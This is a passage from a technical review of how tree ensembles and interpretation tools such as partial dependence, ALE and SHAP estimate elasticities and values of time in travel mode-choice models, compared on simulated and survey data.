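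If the forest's software places each cut midway between neighbouring observed values, as many packages do, the cuts on waiting time are at 4 and 6.5 minutes, plus some at 5.5 in small groups where nobody had a 5-minute wait. One extra minute turns a 5-minute wait into 6, which is still below 6.5. An 8-minute wait is already above every cut. A 3-minute wait becomes 4 and lands exactly on a cut, so the result depends on whether the software sends ties left or right. (*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* assumes that such ties never happen, which is reasonable for continuous data but not for these waits.) If ties go left, one more minute changes almost nothing in anyone's prediction.

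Because trees may not react to small changes, Zhao and colleagues used an increase of two minutes. This takes people from 3 to 5 minutes, past the cut at 4, and from 5 to 7, past the cut at 6.5. The two-sevenths of people at 8 minutes still cross no cut. Dividing the overall effect of −0.83 by the remaining five-sevenths gives the in-range effect of −1.16. This correction leaves the travel time effect unchanged because few trips were near the 34-minute maximum.

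The corrected figure for waiting is probably still too large. The forest treats people who go from 5 to 7 minutes as if they waited 8, so it predicts their response to three extra minutes, which the calculation then divides by two. If every minute matters equally, the predicted response to a two-minute increase is, for the average in-range respondent, the response to 2.4 minutes. Correcting for this reduces the effect from −1.16 to about −0.97 percentage points per minute, a third of the MNL's −2.93.

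Adding a whole transfer or pickup always moves an in-range respondent past the midpoint between two levels, so neither the step size nor the zero effects at the top level can explain why the forest's in-range effects for these two variables are so far below the MNL's. One possible explanation is how the trees are grown.

### Leaf size, depth and the number of trees

Smaller leaves make the steps narrower, but each leaf's prediction is then based on fewer people. If the true probability is again f(x) = x and a single tree divides 1,000 people evenly into leaves of 10, the tree has 100 steps. In the middle of the range, the share of bus users in a leaf has a standard error of about 0.16, while the true difference between neighbouring leaves is only 0.01. About 48% of the jumps there therefore go down instead of up, and people who cross them get an effect of the wrong sign.

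With 100 people per leaf, the tree has 10 steps, and only about 8% of the jumps in the middle of the range are in the wrong direction. But each step is ten times as wide, so an increase of 0.001 changes the prediction for only 1% of people. To match the ideal staircase, with 100 steps and errors of around 0.005, each leaf would need about 10,000 people and the survey would need a million.

Averaging many trees makes these jumps smaller but does not remove them, since all the trees draw on the same respondents. If bus users happen to be unusually common among respondents with 17-minute trips, most of the trees will fit this pattern.

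A tree's depth limits how many inputs can affect its prediction for a given person. The forest that Martín-Baos and colleagues tuned for London had 35 input columns and 180 trees of up to ten levels. A person's path through any one of those trees passes through at most ten tests, so at least 25 columns are not tested on it. Changing any one of those columns has no effect on that tree's prediction for that person, however large the change. The pruned tree in the Michigan comparison had only six leaves and therefore five tests, so at least 11 of its 16 inputs had a marginal effect of zero for every respondent.

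This could explain part of the remaining gap in the Michigan results. Because splits favour inputs with many possible cuts, a path may well have no test on transfers, and that tree's prediction then does not change when the analyst adds a transfer. The forest's response should therefore be weakest for variables with few levels and strongest for travel time, which is the pattern in the data. Deeper trees would include more tests on each path but would also have smaller leaves and noisier jumps in their predictions.

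Adding trees to a forest can make the steps in its predictions smaller, but it can't add steps where the data allow no new cuts. If the predicted probability is the fraction of 500 trees that vote for transit, it can change only in units of 0.2 percentage points. With 5,000 trees, the unit falls to 0.02 points. Waiting time still has only three possible cut points, at 4, 5.5 and 6.5 minutes, however many trees the forest has.

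In boosting, later trees may fail to smooth a jump that an earlier tree made. *Gradient boosting machine with partially randomized decision trees* (2020) explains that if a tree splits between two neighbouring training points and fits both well, the remaining errors at those points are close to zero, so later trees have almost nothing to correct and the gap between the two predictions stays. If the errors are still large, the next tree may split in the same place and widen the gap. The paper proposes partly randomizing how the trees are built to avoid this.

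Even thousands of boosted trees can give the wrong slope. The XGBoost model for London used 2,789 rounds with one tree for each of four modes, or 11,156 trees, each with up to 127 cuts. Its steps must have been far narrower than the forest's, but its median value of time for car trips was about −£10 an hour, which would mean drivers pay to spend longer on the road.

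## What partial dependence and related plots measure

A single estimate, such as the −£10 value of time for London drivers, does not show where along an input's range a model goes wrong. To find out, analysts plot the predictions against the input, usually in a partial dependence plot, which Friedman (2001) introduced alongside gradient boosting in *Greedy function approximation*. When the input is a bus fare, the plot looks like a demand curve, with the fare on one axis and the probability of taking the bus on the other. *Modeling Heterogeneity in Mode-Switching Behavior Under a Mobility-on-Demand Transit System* treats the plot's slope as the machine-learning counterpart of a logit coefficient, but that slope can be far from the response a planner needs.

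### Giving everyone the same value

The partial dependence of a model f on an input, at the value x, is

PD(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ f(x, cᵢ)

where N is the number of people in the data and cᵢ stands for all of person i's other inputs. To draw the plot for bus time, the analyst writes 10 minutes in the bus-time column for everybody, leaves the other columns alone, and averages the predicted probabilities. Repeating this for 15 minutes, 20 minutes and so on gives the curve.

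The market-level marginal effect instead shifts each person from their own current value. Suppose a model gives three travellers these probabilities of taking the bus:

| Traveller | Bus time now | At 10 min | At 15 min | At 20 min | At 25 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 min | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Ben | 15 min | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Cat | 20 min | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
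| Partial dependence | | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The plot falls by 4 percentage points a minute. But if roadworks add five minutes to every trip, Ana's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.85, Ben's from 0.50 to 0.45 and Cat's from 0.20 to 0.15. The predicted share falls from 53% to 48%, or 1 point a minute. The plot is four times as steep because it includes changes that nobody would face, such as Ana's trip going from 15 minutes to 20.

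The two measures agree when each person's probability changes linearly. Partial dependence is also the right measure when the policy gives everyone the same value, as when a city replaces distance-based fares with a flat fare.

The Michigan data show a gap of this kind. *Modeling Heterogeneity* summarises each plot by the slope of the line joining its two ends. For the boosted model, the slope for travel time is −1.8 points per minute, while the paper's marginal effects, which shift each person from their own time, imply about −2.5. The line gives equal weight to every minute between 6.2 and 34, including the nearly flat stretch below 10 minutes, where few trips lie. The slope for transfers is −7.5 points, between the paper's marginal effects for adding a transfer and for removing one. The ratio of the two slopes makes a transfer equivalent to 4.2 minutes of travel, more than the marginal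 effects imply for either adding or removing one. Because the slopes are in units of probability and logit coefficients are in units of utility, the slopes should be compared with the logit's marginal effects.

### Trips that nobody made

Partial dependence has a more serious problem when two inputs rise and fall together. Suppose a survey contains equal numbers of four kinds of trip. Their fares are $1, $2, $3 and $4, their distances are 2, 4, 6 and 8 km, and the shares of travellers who took the bus are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. A tree can reproduce these shares by splitting only on the fare or only on the distance, because either one identifies the kind of trip. A forest that picks inputs at random will contain both sorts of tree. If half are of each sort, the partial dependence on the fare is:

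| Fare | Trees that split on fare | Trees that split on distance | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| $2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| $3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| $4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

If only the fare matters, the true response is −20 points per dollar and the forest's is −10. The forest has divided one effect between two inputs, and the plot for distance shows the other half. Raising each person's own fare by a dollar would also give half the true response, because half the trees do not use the fare.

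Each point on the plot also depends on trips that do not exist. The value at $4 includes the prediction for a 2 km trip that costs $4. The fare trees predict a probability of 0.2 for this trip, and the distance trees predict 0.8. A third tree, which splits first on the fare at $2.50 and then on distance within each half, predicts 0.4. All three make the same prediction for every trip in the survey, so testing them on similar trips cannot show which is right.

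Fares and distances are rarely so closely tied in real data, and the few short, expensive trips give the trees something to learn from. To see whether this is enough, Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, fitted forests to 200 points in which the outcome was x₁ plus noise and a second input, x₂, had no effect but had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. They repeated this 100 times. Where the data were dense, the forests' predictions depended almost entirely on x₁. In the two empty corners, where one input is high and the other low, the predictions also changed with x₂. A leaf that covers an empty corner gets its prediction from training points at one end of the data or the other, depending on the tree's splits. The average over many trees therefore varies with both inputs, and the forest appears to respond to x₂.

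Correlation can also make a forest's estimated response steeper. In a larger experiment with ten inputs, Hooker and Mentch gave two correlated inputs the same true effect as three independent ones. Forests usually flatten the response near the ends of an input's range. The partial dependence curve for a correlated input was less flattened than when all the inputs were independent. They attribute this to the extra splits that two correlated inputs attract when both matter. An analyst who ranked the inputs by the steepness of their curves would put the correlated ones ahead of others with equal effects.

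The error comes from combining correlated inputs with a flexible model. Hooker and Mentch prove that in a linear regression the slope of the partial dependence equals the fitted coefficient however strong the correlation, because the model keeps the same slope in regions without data. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, simulated 1,250 observations with two inputs correlated at 0.9 and a true partial dependence that was a line with a slope of 1. The mean squared error of the estimated curve was 0.28 for a carefully tuned XGBoost model and 0.005 for an additive model built from smooth curves. Eight times as much data reduced XGBoost's bias only from about 0.54 to 0.42.

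A common check for correlated inputs is the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of an input's variance that the other inputs can predict. *Modeling Heterogeneity* reports that all its factors are below the usual threshold of 5 and concludes that correlation is not a concern. That threshold suits logit models, where correlation mainly makes coefficients less precise. The two inputs in Hooker and Mentch's small experiment are also below it, with a factor of about 4.9.

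Another option is to drop correlated inputs. Dahmen, Weikl and Bogenberger (2024), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Mode Choice Modeling on Tracking-Based Revealed Preference Data*, studied trips that a smartphone app recorded around Munich. They kept trip length and dropped car cost, walking time and cycling time, because all four had correlations above 0.96 with one another. This avoids evaluating the model at combinations of the four inputs that have no data, but the model cannot predict how people would respond to a higher cost of driving.

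### One curve per person

A plot of averages can also hide people who respond in opposite directions. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) proposed drawing a separate curve for each person, called an individual conditional expectation curve, which shows how the prediction changes as one input changes and the others stay fixed. The rows for Ana, Ben and Cat are three such curves, and the partial dependence is their average.

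In one of their simulations, the outcome falls by 5 for each unit of x₂ when a third input is negative and rises by 5 when it is positive. In a boosted model fitted to 1,000 observations, the partial dependence on x₂ was almost flat, which suggests x₂ does not matter, while the individual curves separated into a rising group and a falling group. They also suggest starting all the curves from the same point, which makes differences in slope easier to see, and plotting each curve's derivative, after smoothing the curve if the model is a tree ensemble.

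In travel data, the groups are more likely to differ in how strongly they respond than in the direction of the response. *Modeling Heterogeneity* averages the individual curves separately for people who currently drive, walk, cycle or take the bus. The slopes below are in percentage points, and the last two columns show them divided by the slope for travel time.

| Current mode | One more minute | One more transfer | One more pickup | Transfer, in minutes | Pickup, in minutes |
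|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | −2.3 | −10.8 | −7.7 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Walking | −1.3 | −4.3 | −3.4 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Cycling | −1.4 | −2.9 | −1.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Bus | −2.3 | −10.8 | −2.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

The slopes for walkers and cyclists are small partly because they chose to switch only 20% and 13% of the time, respectively, and a probability near zero cannot fall much. Dividing by the travel time slope removes much of this effect. After this division, drivers and bus users dislike transfers equally, but an extra pickup is equivalent to about three minutes of travel for drivers and one minute for bus users. A single average curve would have hidden this difference, which matters when designing a shared shuttle.

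Individual curves are noisier than their average, so some of them will cross even when everyone responds alike. Goldstein and colleagues propose a visual test. The analyst generates 19 artificial datasets in which the input has the same effect on everybody, fits the same kind of model to each, and hides the real plot among the 19 others. If a viewer can pick it out, the differences between individuals' responses are significant at the 5% level. The real plot was easy to identify in data from a depression trial but easy to confuse with an artificial one in data on wine quality. The same test could show whether the apparent preference for a transfer among some Michigan walkers and bus users is more than noise in the trees.

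Marking each observation's actual value on its curve shows how much of the curve is extrapolation. In the wine data, a neural network's predicted quality for low-alcohol wines turned upwards at high pH, but the plot had no marks there because the data contained no such wines. Extrapolation can still be correct. In a simulation where one quarter of the input space was empty, a forest extended the pattern from the neighbouring data into that quarter, and the pattern happened to match the formula that generated the data.

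### Accumulated local effects

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, designed a plot that stays close to the data. The simplest way to do this would be to average, for each fare, the predictions for people who actually face roughly that fare. But people with high fares also have long trips, so this average would mix the effect of the fare with that of distance. Apley averages changes in the predictions instead, and then adds them up. The result is called the accumulated local effect (ALE):

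ALE(x) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(zₖ, cᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, cᵢ)] − constant

The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the input's range into intervals with boundaries z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on, usually so that each contains the same number of people.
2. For each of the nₖ people in interval k, predict the probability at the interval's upper and lower boundaries, keeping their other inputs, and take the difference.
3. Average the differences within each interval.
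4. Add the averages from the lowest interval up to the one that contains x, then subtract a constant so that the curve has a mean of zero.

With boundaries 50 cents apart, a short trip that costs $1.20 needs predictions at $1.00 and $1.50, but never at $4. Each difference compares two predictions for the same person, so the effect of distance cancels out. The method needs only two predictions per person, while a partial dependence plot with 50 points needs 50.

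Apley tested partial dependence and ALE plots on a single tree with 100 leaves, a size chosen by cross-validation. The data were 200 points scattered closely around the line x₂ = x₁, with an outcome of exactly x₁ + x₂². At low values of x₁ the partial dependence was much too high, because it averaged in predictions from the corner where x₁ is low and x₂ is high, which had no data. The ALE curves were close to the true straight line for x₁ and the true parabola for x₂. They were also accurate in 50 repetitions with noisy data and neural networks, while many of the partial dependence curves were useless. In the simulation by Heiß and colleagues, the mean squared error for the tuned XGBoost model was 0.016 with ALE and 0.28 with partial dependence, each measured against its own true curve.

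The survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) recommends ALE when inputs are correlated and partial dependence when they are independent. This is good advice for tree ensembles, but ALE also has limitations.

ALE cannot undo the division of one effect between two inputs. In the example with fares and distances, lowering a person's fare from $2 to $1 changes the fare trees' prediction by 0.2 and leaves the distance trees' prediction unchanged. The forest's ALE curve therefore falls by 10 percentage points per dollar, the same as its partial dependence. The curve accurately describes the forest's predictions, but the forest's estimate of the fare effect is wrong.

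An ALE curve can also misrepresent the effect of a large change, because it joins the responses of different people. Suppose the intervals are 10 to 15, 15 to 20 and 20 to 25 minutes, and Ana, Ben and Cat have trips of 10, 15 and 20 minutes. Each person's probability falls by 0.05 over their own interval, so the curve falls by 0.15 between 10 and 25 minutes. That slope of 1 point a minute is correct when everyone's trip gets five minutes longer, but if Ana's own trip went from 10 minutes to 25, her probability would fall by 0.60. Apley illustrates the same difficulty with a model whose outcome is the product of two correlated inputs. The partial dependence on either input is flat and the ALE curve is a parabola, and Apley advises against interpreting either plot without also plotting the two inputs together.

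Finally, an ALE curve needs enough people in every interval. Heiß and colleagues show that its sampling variance depends on the number of people in each interval, while the variance of a partial dependence curve depends on the size of the whole sample. Both variances are also larger when the effect of the input depends on the values of other inputs. They compared curves computed on 1,250 training observations with curves computed on 250 held-out observations. For one input of a deliberately overfitted XGBoost model, the total variance of the ALE curve was 0.10 on the training data and 0.60 on the held-out data, while that of the partial dependence curve was 0.23 and 0.24. They found little harm in using the training data, and recommend averaging over cross-validation folds if the model may be overfitted. Waiting time in the Michigan survey had only three values, so an ALE plot of it would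 contain two steps, regardless of the number of respondents.

### Why Shapley values are not elasticities

Many recent studies of mode choice use Shapley values, usually computed with SHAP, instead of plotting responses. Shapley values divide one prediction among the inputs. The calculation starts from the average prediction and reveals the person's inputs one at a time, recording the change in the prediction each time. These changes depend on the order, so an input's Shapley value is the average change from revealing it, taken over all possible orders. The inputs not yet revealed take their values from a reference, which may be one typical case or a sample of the training data (*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, 2026).

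For a linear model, the Shapley value is β(x − μ), where μ is the average of the input, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). Suppose each minute lowers the probability of taking the bus by 2 points and the average trip takes 20 minutes:

| Bus time | Shapley value of bus time | Effect of one more minute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 min | +20 points | −2 points |
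| 20 min | 0 | −2 points |
| 30 min | −20 points | −2 points |

All three travellers respond identically, but their Shapley values differ, and the average traveller's value is zero. Shapley values are in percentage points, not percentage points per minute, and their size depends on the reference. If the reference were a 10-minute trip, the value for the 30-minute traveller would be −40. A person's SHAP values always add up to the difference between that person's prediction and the average, but this doesn't show how the prediction would change if the bus were slower.

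Studies often rank inputs by their average absolute Shapley value. In the linear model, this is the absolute value of β multiplied by the input's average distance from its mean. If nearly everyone in a city pays the same fare, the fare will rank low even if raising it would drive many passengers away.

*Uncovering taste heterogeneity and non-linearity for urban mode choice using SHAP* (Weißhaar, 2023) ranked inputs this way for a random forest fitted to 81,005 trips in London. Averaged over the four modes, car ownership contributed 7.6 points, walking time 4.9 and traffic variability 3.3, while travel costs were relatively unimportant. The ranking also reflects how much costs varied between trips, so it does not show that Londoners are insensitive to cost.

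Weißhaar compared the forest with an MNL and found that the two models differed in how important several inputs were. The forest predicted better, with an average log-loss of 0.606 on held-out trips against 0.750 for the MNL, but the MNL is a weak benchmark for behaviour. Its positive coefficient for interchanges means that an extra change of train or bus makes public transport more attractive, and its time and cost coefficients imply a value of time of about £46 an hour for a 40-year-old. The differences in importance therefore don't show which model is right.

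Plotting an input's Shapley values against the input itself comes closer to measuring a response. In the linear model, the slope of this plot is β. When inputs are correlated, however, the result depends on how the calculation fills in the inputs not yet revealed. One version draws them without regard to the inputs already revealed, which again produces trips that nobody made. The other draws them from people who resemble the traveller on the revealed inputs, which can give credit to an input that the model does not use. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) demonstrates this for Shapley effects, a related measure that divides up the variance of the outcome. An input absent from the formula still gets a positive share because it is correlated with one that is present. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes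 more generally that the two approaches often give drastically different rankings when inputs are highly correlated.

Such a plot can be hard to interpret. In the Munich study, Dahmen and colleagues computed Shapley values for an XGBoost model that predicted 79.0% of trips correctly, against 57.7% for an MNL. Leakage may have inflated the difference, because they shuffled the trips at random and participants recorded 209 days on average. For ticket prices between about €1.50 and €4, the price had a negative Shapley value for walking. If this were a response to price, moderately expensive tickets would discourage people from walking. Dahmen and colleagues suggest that it reflects the type of trip instead, because a regular single ticket costs €1.80 or €3.60 and people buy these tickets for inner-city journeys that are inconvenient on foot.

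For holders of a monthly pass, Dahmen and colleagues calculated the price input by dividing an assumed pass price of €64 by the number of trips, so passengers who travelled more had lower prices. The Shapley value of the price therefore partly measures habit. Their Shapley values also can't be compared with Weißhaar's percentage points. For walking, trip length has an average absolute value of 2.4, which is too large to be a probability and must refer to the model's scores. Dahmen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how changing an input changes the model's output, which is necessary for calculating an elasticity.

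## Comparisons with known answers and with survey data

A survey cannot show whether a model's elasticities are right, because nobody knows how the respondents would have reacted to a change. In *A prediction and behavioural analysis of machine learning methods*, Martín-Baos and colleagues therefore simulated choices from formulas they chose, so they knew each simulated person's true willingness to pay. They fitted the same types of model to the simulated choices and then to three real travel surveys.

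### The simulated choices

Each simulated person chooses among three alternatives. An alternative offers an amount x of some good and an amount of money I, and people like more of both. The six numbers that describe a person are independent of one another and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The known part of utility follows one of two formulas:

Linear: V = x + βI

Cobb-Douglas: V = x · I^β

With linear utility, one more unit of x is worth 1/β units of money to everyone. With Cobb-Douglas utility, it is worth I/(βx), which varies from person to person. The median is still 1/β, but a quarter of people have values below half the median and another quarter have values above twice the median.

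Martín-Baos and colleagues set β to 0.5, 1 or 2 and drew the random part of utility from either a Gumbel or a normal distribution. This gave twelve datasets, each with 10,000 people for training and 1,000 for testing. They fitted an MNL, a random forest, XGBoost, a support vector machine, a neural network with one hidden layer, and a deeper neural network to each dataset. The MNL always had a linear utility, so its formula was wrong for the Cobb-Douglas data. A search algorithm tried 1,000 settings for each of the other models and kept the one with the lowest log-loss in fivefold cross-validation.

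These data rule out several explanations for bad estimates. The inputs are independent, so confounding cannot distort the fitted response, and a forest cannot split one effect between two correlated inputs. Each person makes a single choice, so there is no leakage. The sample of 10,000 choices for six inputs is large by the standards of travel surveys. Any remaining errors come from how the models fit the data and how the analyst turns predictions into indicators.

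All the models predicted well. In the dataset with linear utility, Gumbel errors and β = 1, someone who knew every V exactly would predict 66.8% of the test choices correctly, because the random errors determine the rest. The MNL predicted 66.3% correctly, XGBoost 65.8% and the forest 64.2%.

### Market shares under changed conditions

On the unchanged test data, every model except the deeper neural network predicted the three market shares with an average error of about half a percentage point or less. Within each dataset, these models had nearly the same error, so the errors mostly reflect chance differences between the 1,000 test people and the whole population.

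Accurate predictions of current shares are weak evidence that a model predicts responses to changes well. Muñoz, Hess and colleagues (2026), in *Using machine learning metrics to provide deeper insights into the performance*, point out that large errors for individuals can cancel out when an analyst compares only total shares. In an extreme case, a model that gives everybody a 35% probability of taking the bus predicts a 35% bus share perfectly, but all its elasticities are zero. Muñoz and colleagues propose checking the average probability that a model gives to each alternative separately for the people who chose the car, the bus and so on. The constant model would fail this check because its bus probability is 35% in every group.

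Martín-Baos and colleagues then created two scenarios that made the first alternative more attractive. One added 0.3 to both its attributes, which put 51% of people outside the range of the training data. The other raised both attributes by 30%, which put 41% outside. The table gives the error in percentage points, averaged over the three alternatives and the six datasets with each type of utility.

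| Change to the first alternative | Utility | MNL | Neural network (one layer) | XGBoost | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 added to both attributes | Linear | 0.7 | 0.9 | 4.3 | 6.4 |
| 0.3 added to both attributes | Cobb-Douglas | 2.9 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 6.7 |
| Both attributes raised by 30% | Linear | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Both attributes raised by 30% | Cobb-Douglas | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.4 |

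In the first scenario, the forest's error ranged from 4.8 to 8.0 points across the twelve datasets. This error is averaged over three alternatives, so it understates the error for the one that changed. With linear utility, Gumbel errors and β = 1, the true share of the first alternative rises from 33.3% to 66.8%, and the forest's average error is 6.0 points. If the forest underestimates the first alternative's share and overestimates the other two equally, as flat predictions beyond the last cut would make it do, it predicts a share of about 58% for the first alternative. It would therefore capture roughly three-quarters of the true increase.

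The MNL's errors were small when its formula was right and grew when the true utility was curved and the change was large. Even then, it did better on average than either tree ensemble. The neural network was the most reliable of the four models across both types of utility.

These are severe tests. If a planner raised one evenly spread attribute by 10%, only about 9% of people would fall outside the range, and the forest's loss from this cause would be much smaller.

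### Willingness to pay

Martín-Baos and colleagues estimated each person's willingness to pay for x with their two-sided numerical derivatives, moving the first alternative's x and I by 0.025 in each direction. They discarded infinite and undefined ratios and removed outliers, defined as values more than 1.5 times the interquartile range beyond the quartiles. The medians were:

| Errors | Utility | Truth | MNL | Neural network (one layer) | XGBoost | Forest |
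|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | Linear | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Gumbel | Linear | 1 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| Gumbel | Linear | 2 | 2.03 | 2.08 | 2.29 | 1.41 |
| Gumbel | Cobb-Douglas | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Gumbel | Cobb-Douglas | 1 | 1.06 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Gumbel | Cobb-Douglas | 2 | 1.73 | 1.88 | 1.49 | 0.77 |
| Normal | Linear | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
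| Normal | Linear | 1 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Normal | Linear | 2 | 1.94 | 2.11 | 2.12 | 1.15 |
| Normal | Cobb-Douglas | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Normal | Cobb-Douglas | 1 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| Normal | Cobb-Douglas | 2 | 1.65 | 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.00 |

The forest's median is too low in all twelve datasets, ranging from 26% to 71% of the true value. XGBoost is within 15% of the true value when utility is linear and 20 to 26% too low when it is Cobb-Douglas. The MNL is almost exact for linear utility but up to 40% too high for Cobb-Douglas. In the two Cobb-Douglas datasets where the true value is 0.5, XGBoost comes closer than the MNL.

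The forest's low median ratios probably don't mean that it undervalues x relative to money. In the datasets with β = 1, x and I enter the utility formula in exactly the same way, so swapping the two columns would leave the data statistically unchanged. A forest picks candidate inputs at random, so it should not systematically favor either one. Its ratios should therefore be above 1 as often as between 0 and 1, yet its medians are 0.48, 0.55, 0.64 and 0.32.

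Negative ratios can explain this. In the Gumbel dataset with linear utility, for someone with a one-in-three probability of choosing the first alternative, the true probability changes by only about 3.8 percentage points over the whole step of 0.05. An error of two points at each end can cancel that change or reverse its sign. If one ratio in five is negative, the median of all the ratios is the 37.5th percentile of the positive ones, which is below 1. Martín-Baos and colleagues report that both tree ensembles' estimates vary widely and sometimes have the wrong sign.

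Ratios of exactly zero are too rare to matter much here. By the same symmetry, they should be about as common as infinite ratios, which make up at most about 1% of the forest's ratios.

The outlier rule can also lower the median. With Cobb-Douglas utility and β = 1, the true values have quartiles of 0.5 and 2, so the rule discards anything above 4.25. This removes the top 12% of the true values and lowers their median from 1 to 0.88. If the medians in the table were calculated after this step, even a perfect model's median would be 12% too low, and the rule would account for about half of XGBoost's shortfall on these data.

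The median of individual ratios is therefore a poor summary of a noisy model. By the same symmetry argument, dividing the average effect of x by the average effect of I should give about 1 for the forest in all four datasets with β = 1. Martín-Baos and colleagues do not report this calculation, but they published their code and data, so anyone could run it.

### Accuracy on real surveys

The three surveys come from Switzerland (1,906 trips), the Netherlands (a random 100,000 of 230,608 trips) and London (81,096 trips). Martín-Baos and colleagues kept each person's trips together when they divided the data, and for London they tested the models on the last year of the survey. The percentages of test trips that the models predicted correctly were:

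| Survey | MNL | Forest | XGBoost | XGBoost's lead over the MNL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 72.0 | 78.2 | 77.6 | 5.6 |
| Netherlands | 65.9 | 69.0 | 69.8 | 3.9 |
| London | 72.5 | 73.6 | 74.7 | 2.2 |

XGBoost's lead over the MNL is least certain in the Swiss data, because the percentages imply a test set of only 568 trips, of which XGBoost predicted 32 more correctly than the MNL did.

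Hillel, one of the paper's five authors, had found similarly small differences when he repeated earlier studies. One of those studies used Mobidrive, a six-week travel diary, split the trips at random, and reported an accuracy of 80.4% for a forest and 53.3% for a logit. Hillel calculated that when a random 30% of this diary is used for testing, 94% of the test trips match a training trip between the same two places, by the same person or household, using the same mode.

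That study also gave the models the recorded duration and cost of each trip. Both depend on the mode the person took, so a model can infer the mode from them. For example, a trip that cost nothing was probably a walk. When Hillel kept each household's trips together and removed these inputs, the forest predicted 61.1% of trips correctly and the logit 58.2%, which reduced the gap from 27 points to 3.

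Some studies also balance the data by duplicating trips made by rarely used modes and dropping trips made by common ones. In the Dutch study that Hillel repeated, each public transport trip appeared about six times on average. Martín-Baos and colleagues warn that balancing biases the predicted market shares. It will therefore distort elasticities, which measure percentage changes in those shares.

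### Values of time from the Swiss and London surveys

The Dutch survey does not record times and costs for each mode, so the paper estimates values of time only for Switzerland and London. For London public transport, the time variable is the time needed to reach and leave the network, because every passenger has it, whereas time on board may be on a bus, a train or both. The medians, in francs or pounds per hour, were:

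| Model | Swiss public transport | Swiss car and other private modes | London public transport | London car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNL | 12.12 | 48.81 | 42.39 | 41.62 |
| Support vector machine | 8.74 | 37.56 | 9.60 | 45.16 |
| Neural network (one layer) | 7.27 | 22.79 | 17.46 | 49.10 |
| Deeper neural network | 4.63 | 30.27 | 11.99 | 50.94 |
| XGBoost | 3.39 | 3.67 | 7.77 | −10.33 |
| Forest | 1.73 | 1.75 | 0.00 | −4.02 |

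XGBoost predicted London trips best but gave the least plausible value for car travel. The problem could not be seen from its market shares, since it predicted a car share of 44.0% for London and the MNL predicted 44.1%.

Martín-Baos and colleagues call an estimate inconsistent if zero lies between the first and third quartiles of the individual values. All eight tree-based estimates are inconsistent by this rule, and so is the support vector machine's estimate for London car trips, even though its median is close to the MNL's. The rule detects individual values scattered around zero, but it would miss a model that gave nearly everyone a negative value, because zero would lie above the third quartile.

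They also suggest reporting whichever consistent machine-learning estimate is closest to the MNL's. This favours estimates that agree with the MNL even if the MNL is wrong, and the true values here are unknown. In three of the four columns, the smooth models agree with the MNL in order of magnitude, though for Swiss private modes the simpler neural network gives less than half the MNL's value. For London public transport, every other model gives less than half of the MNL's £42. XGBoost's median of £7.77 is close to the support vector machine's £9.60, so it may be no worse than the others there, even though XGBoost's individual values are scattered. A linear MNL can also go wrong, as it did when Martín-Baos and colleagues left trip distance out of the Swiss car utility and the value of time became negative.

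Many of the tree ensembles' individual ratios were infinite or undefined:

| Data | Forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 1.0% | 0.04% |
| Switzerland | 50.0% | 57.0% |
| London | 40.6% | 42.9% |

The analysts moved each input up and down by 5% of its standard deviation. The step in the simulations was nearly 9%, but that difference is too small to explain a rise from 0.04% to 43%. The surveys have more inputs to divide the splits among, and costs probably bunch at a few values because many passengers pay the same fare.

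For London, XGBoost has a slightly higher share of invalid ratios than the forest, even though its 11,156 trees could have put a cut within reach of almost everybody. This is probably because the tuned model accepted a cut only if it improved the training objective by a fairly large amount, so many of the later trees may have had few cuts or none. The search also restricted the forest, to at most ten levels per tree. Ten was the best setting for all three surveys, which suggests that the search would have chosen deeper trees if they had been allowed.

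The paper also ranks the inputs by average absolute SHAP value. The six models broadly agreed on the most important ones, which for London were distance, driving time, walking time and car ownership, but not the fare or the cost of driving. A model that estimates the effect of cost poorly can produce almost any value of time. The individual estimates for London car trips are so scattered that the paper plots them on an axis from −£800 to £800 an hour.

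### A 10% change in Bengaluru

Fewer applied studies report how an ensemble's predictions respond to a stated change. Ghosh and Nagaraj (2024), in *Evaluating the Determinants of Mode Choice Using Statistical and Machine Learning Techniques*, surveyed 1,350 low- and lower-middle-income households near metro stations in Bengaluru, India. The data contain 4,394 trips by eight modes. According to the abstract, the random forest was the most accurate model and predicted 60.5% of test trips correctly, but the results give 61.6% for the MNL.

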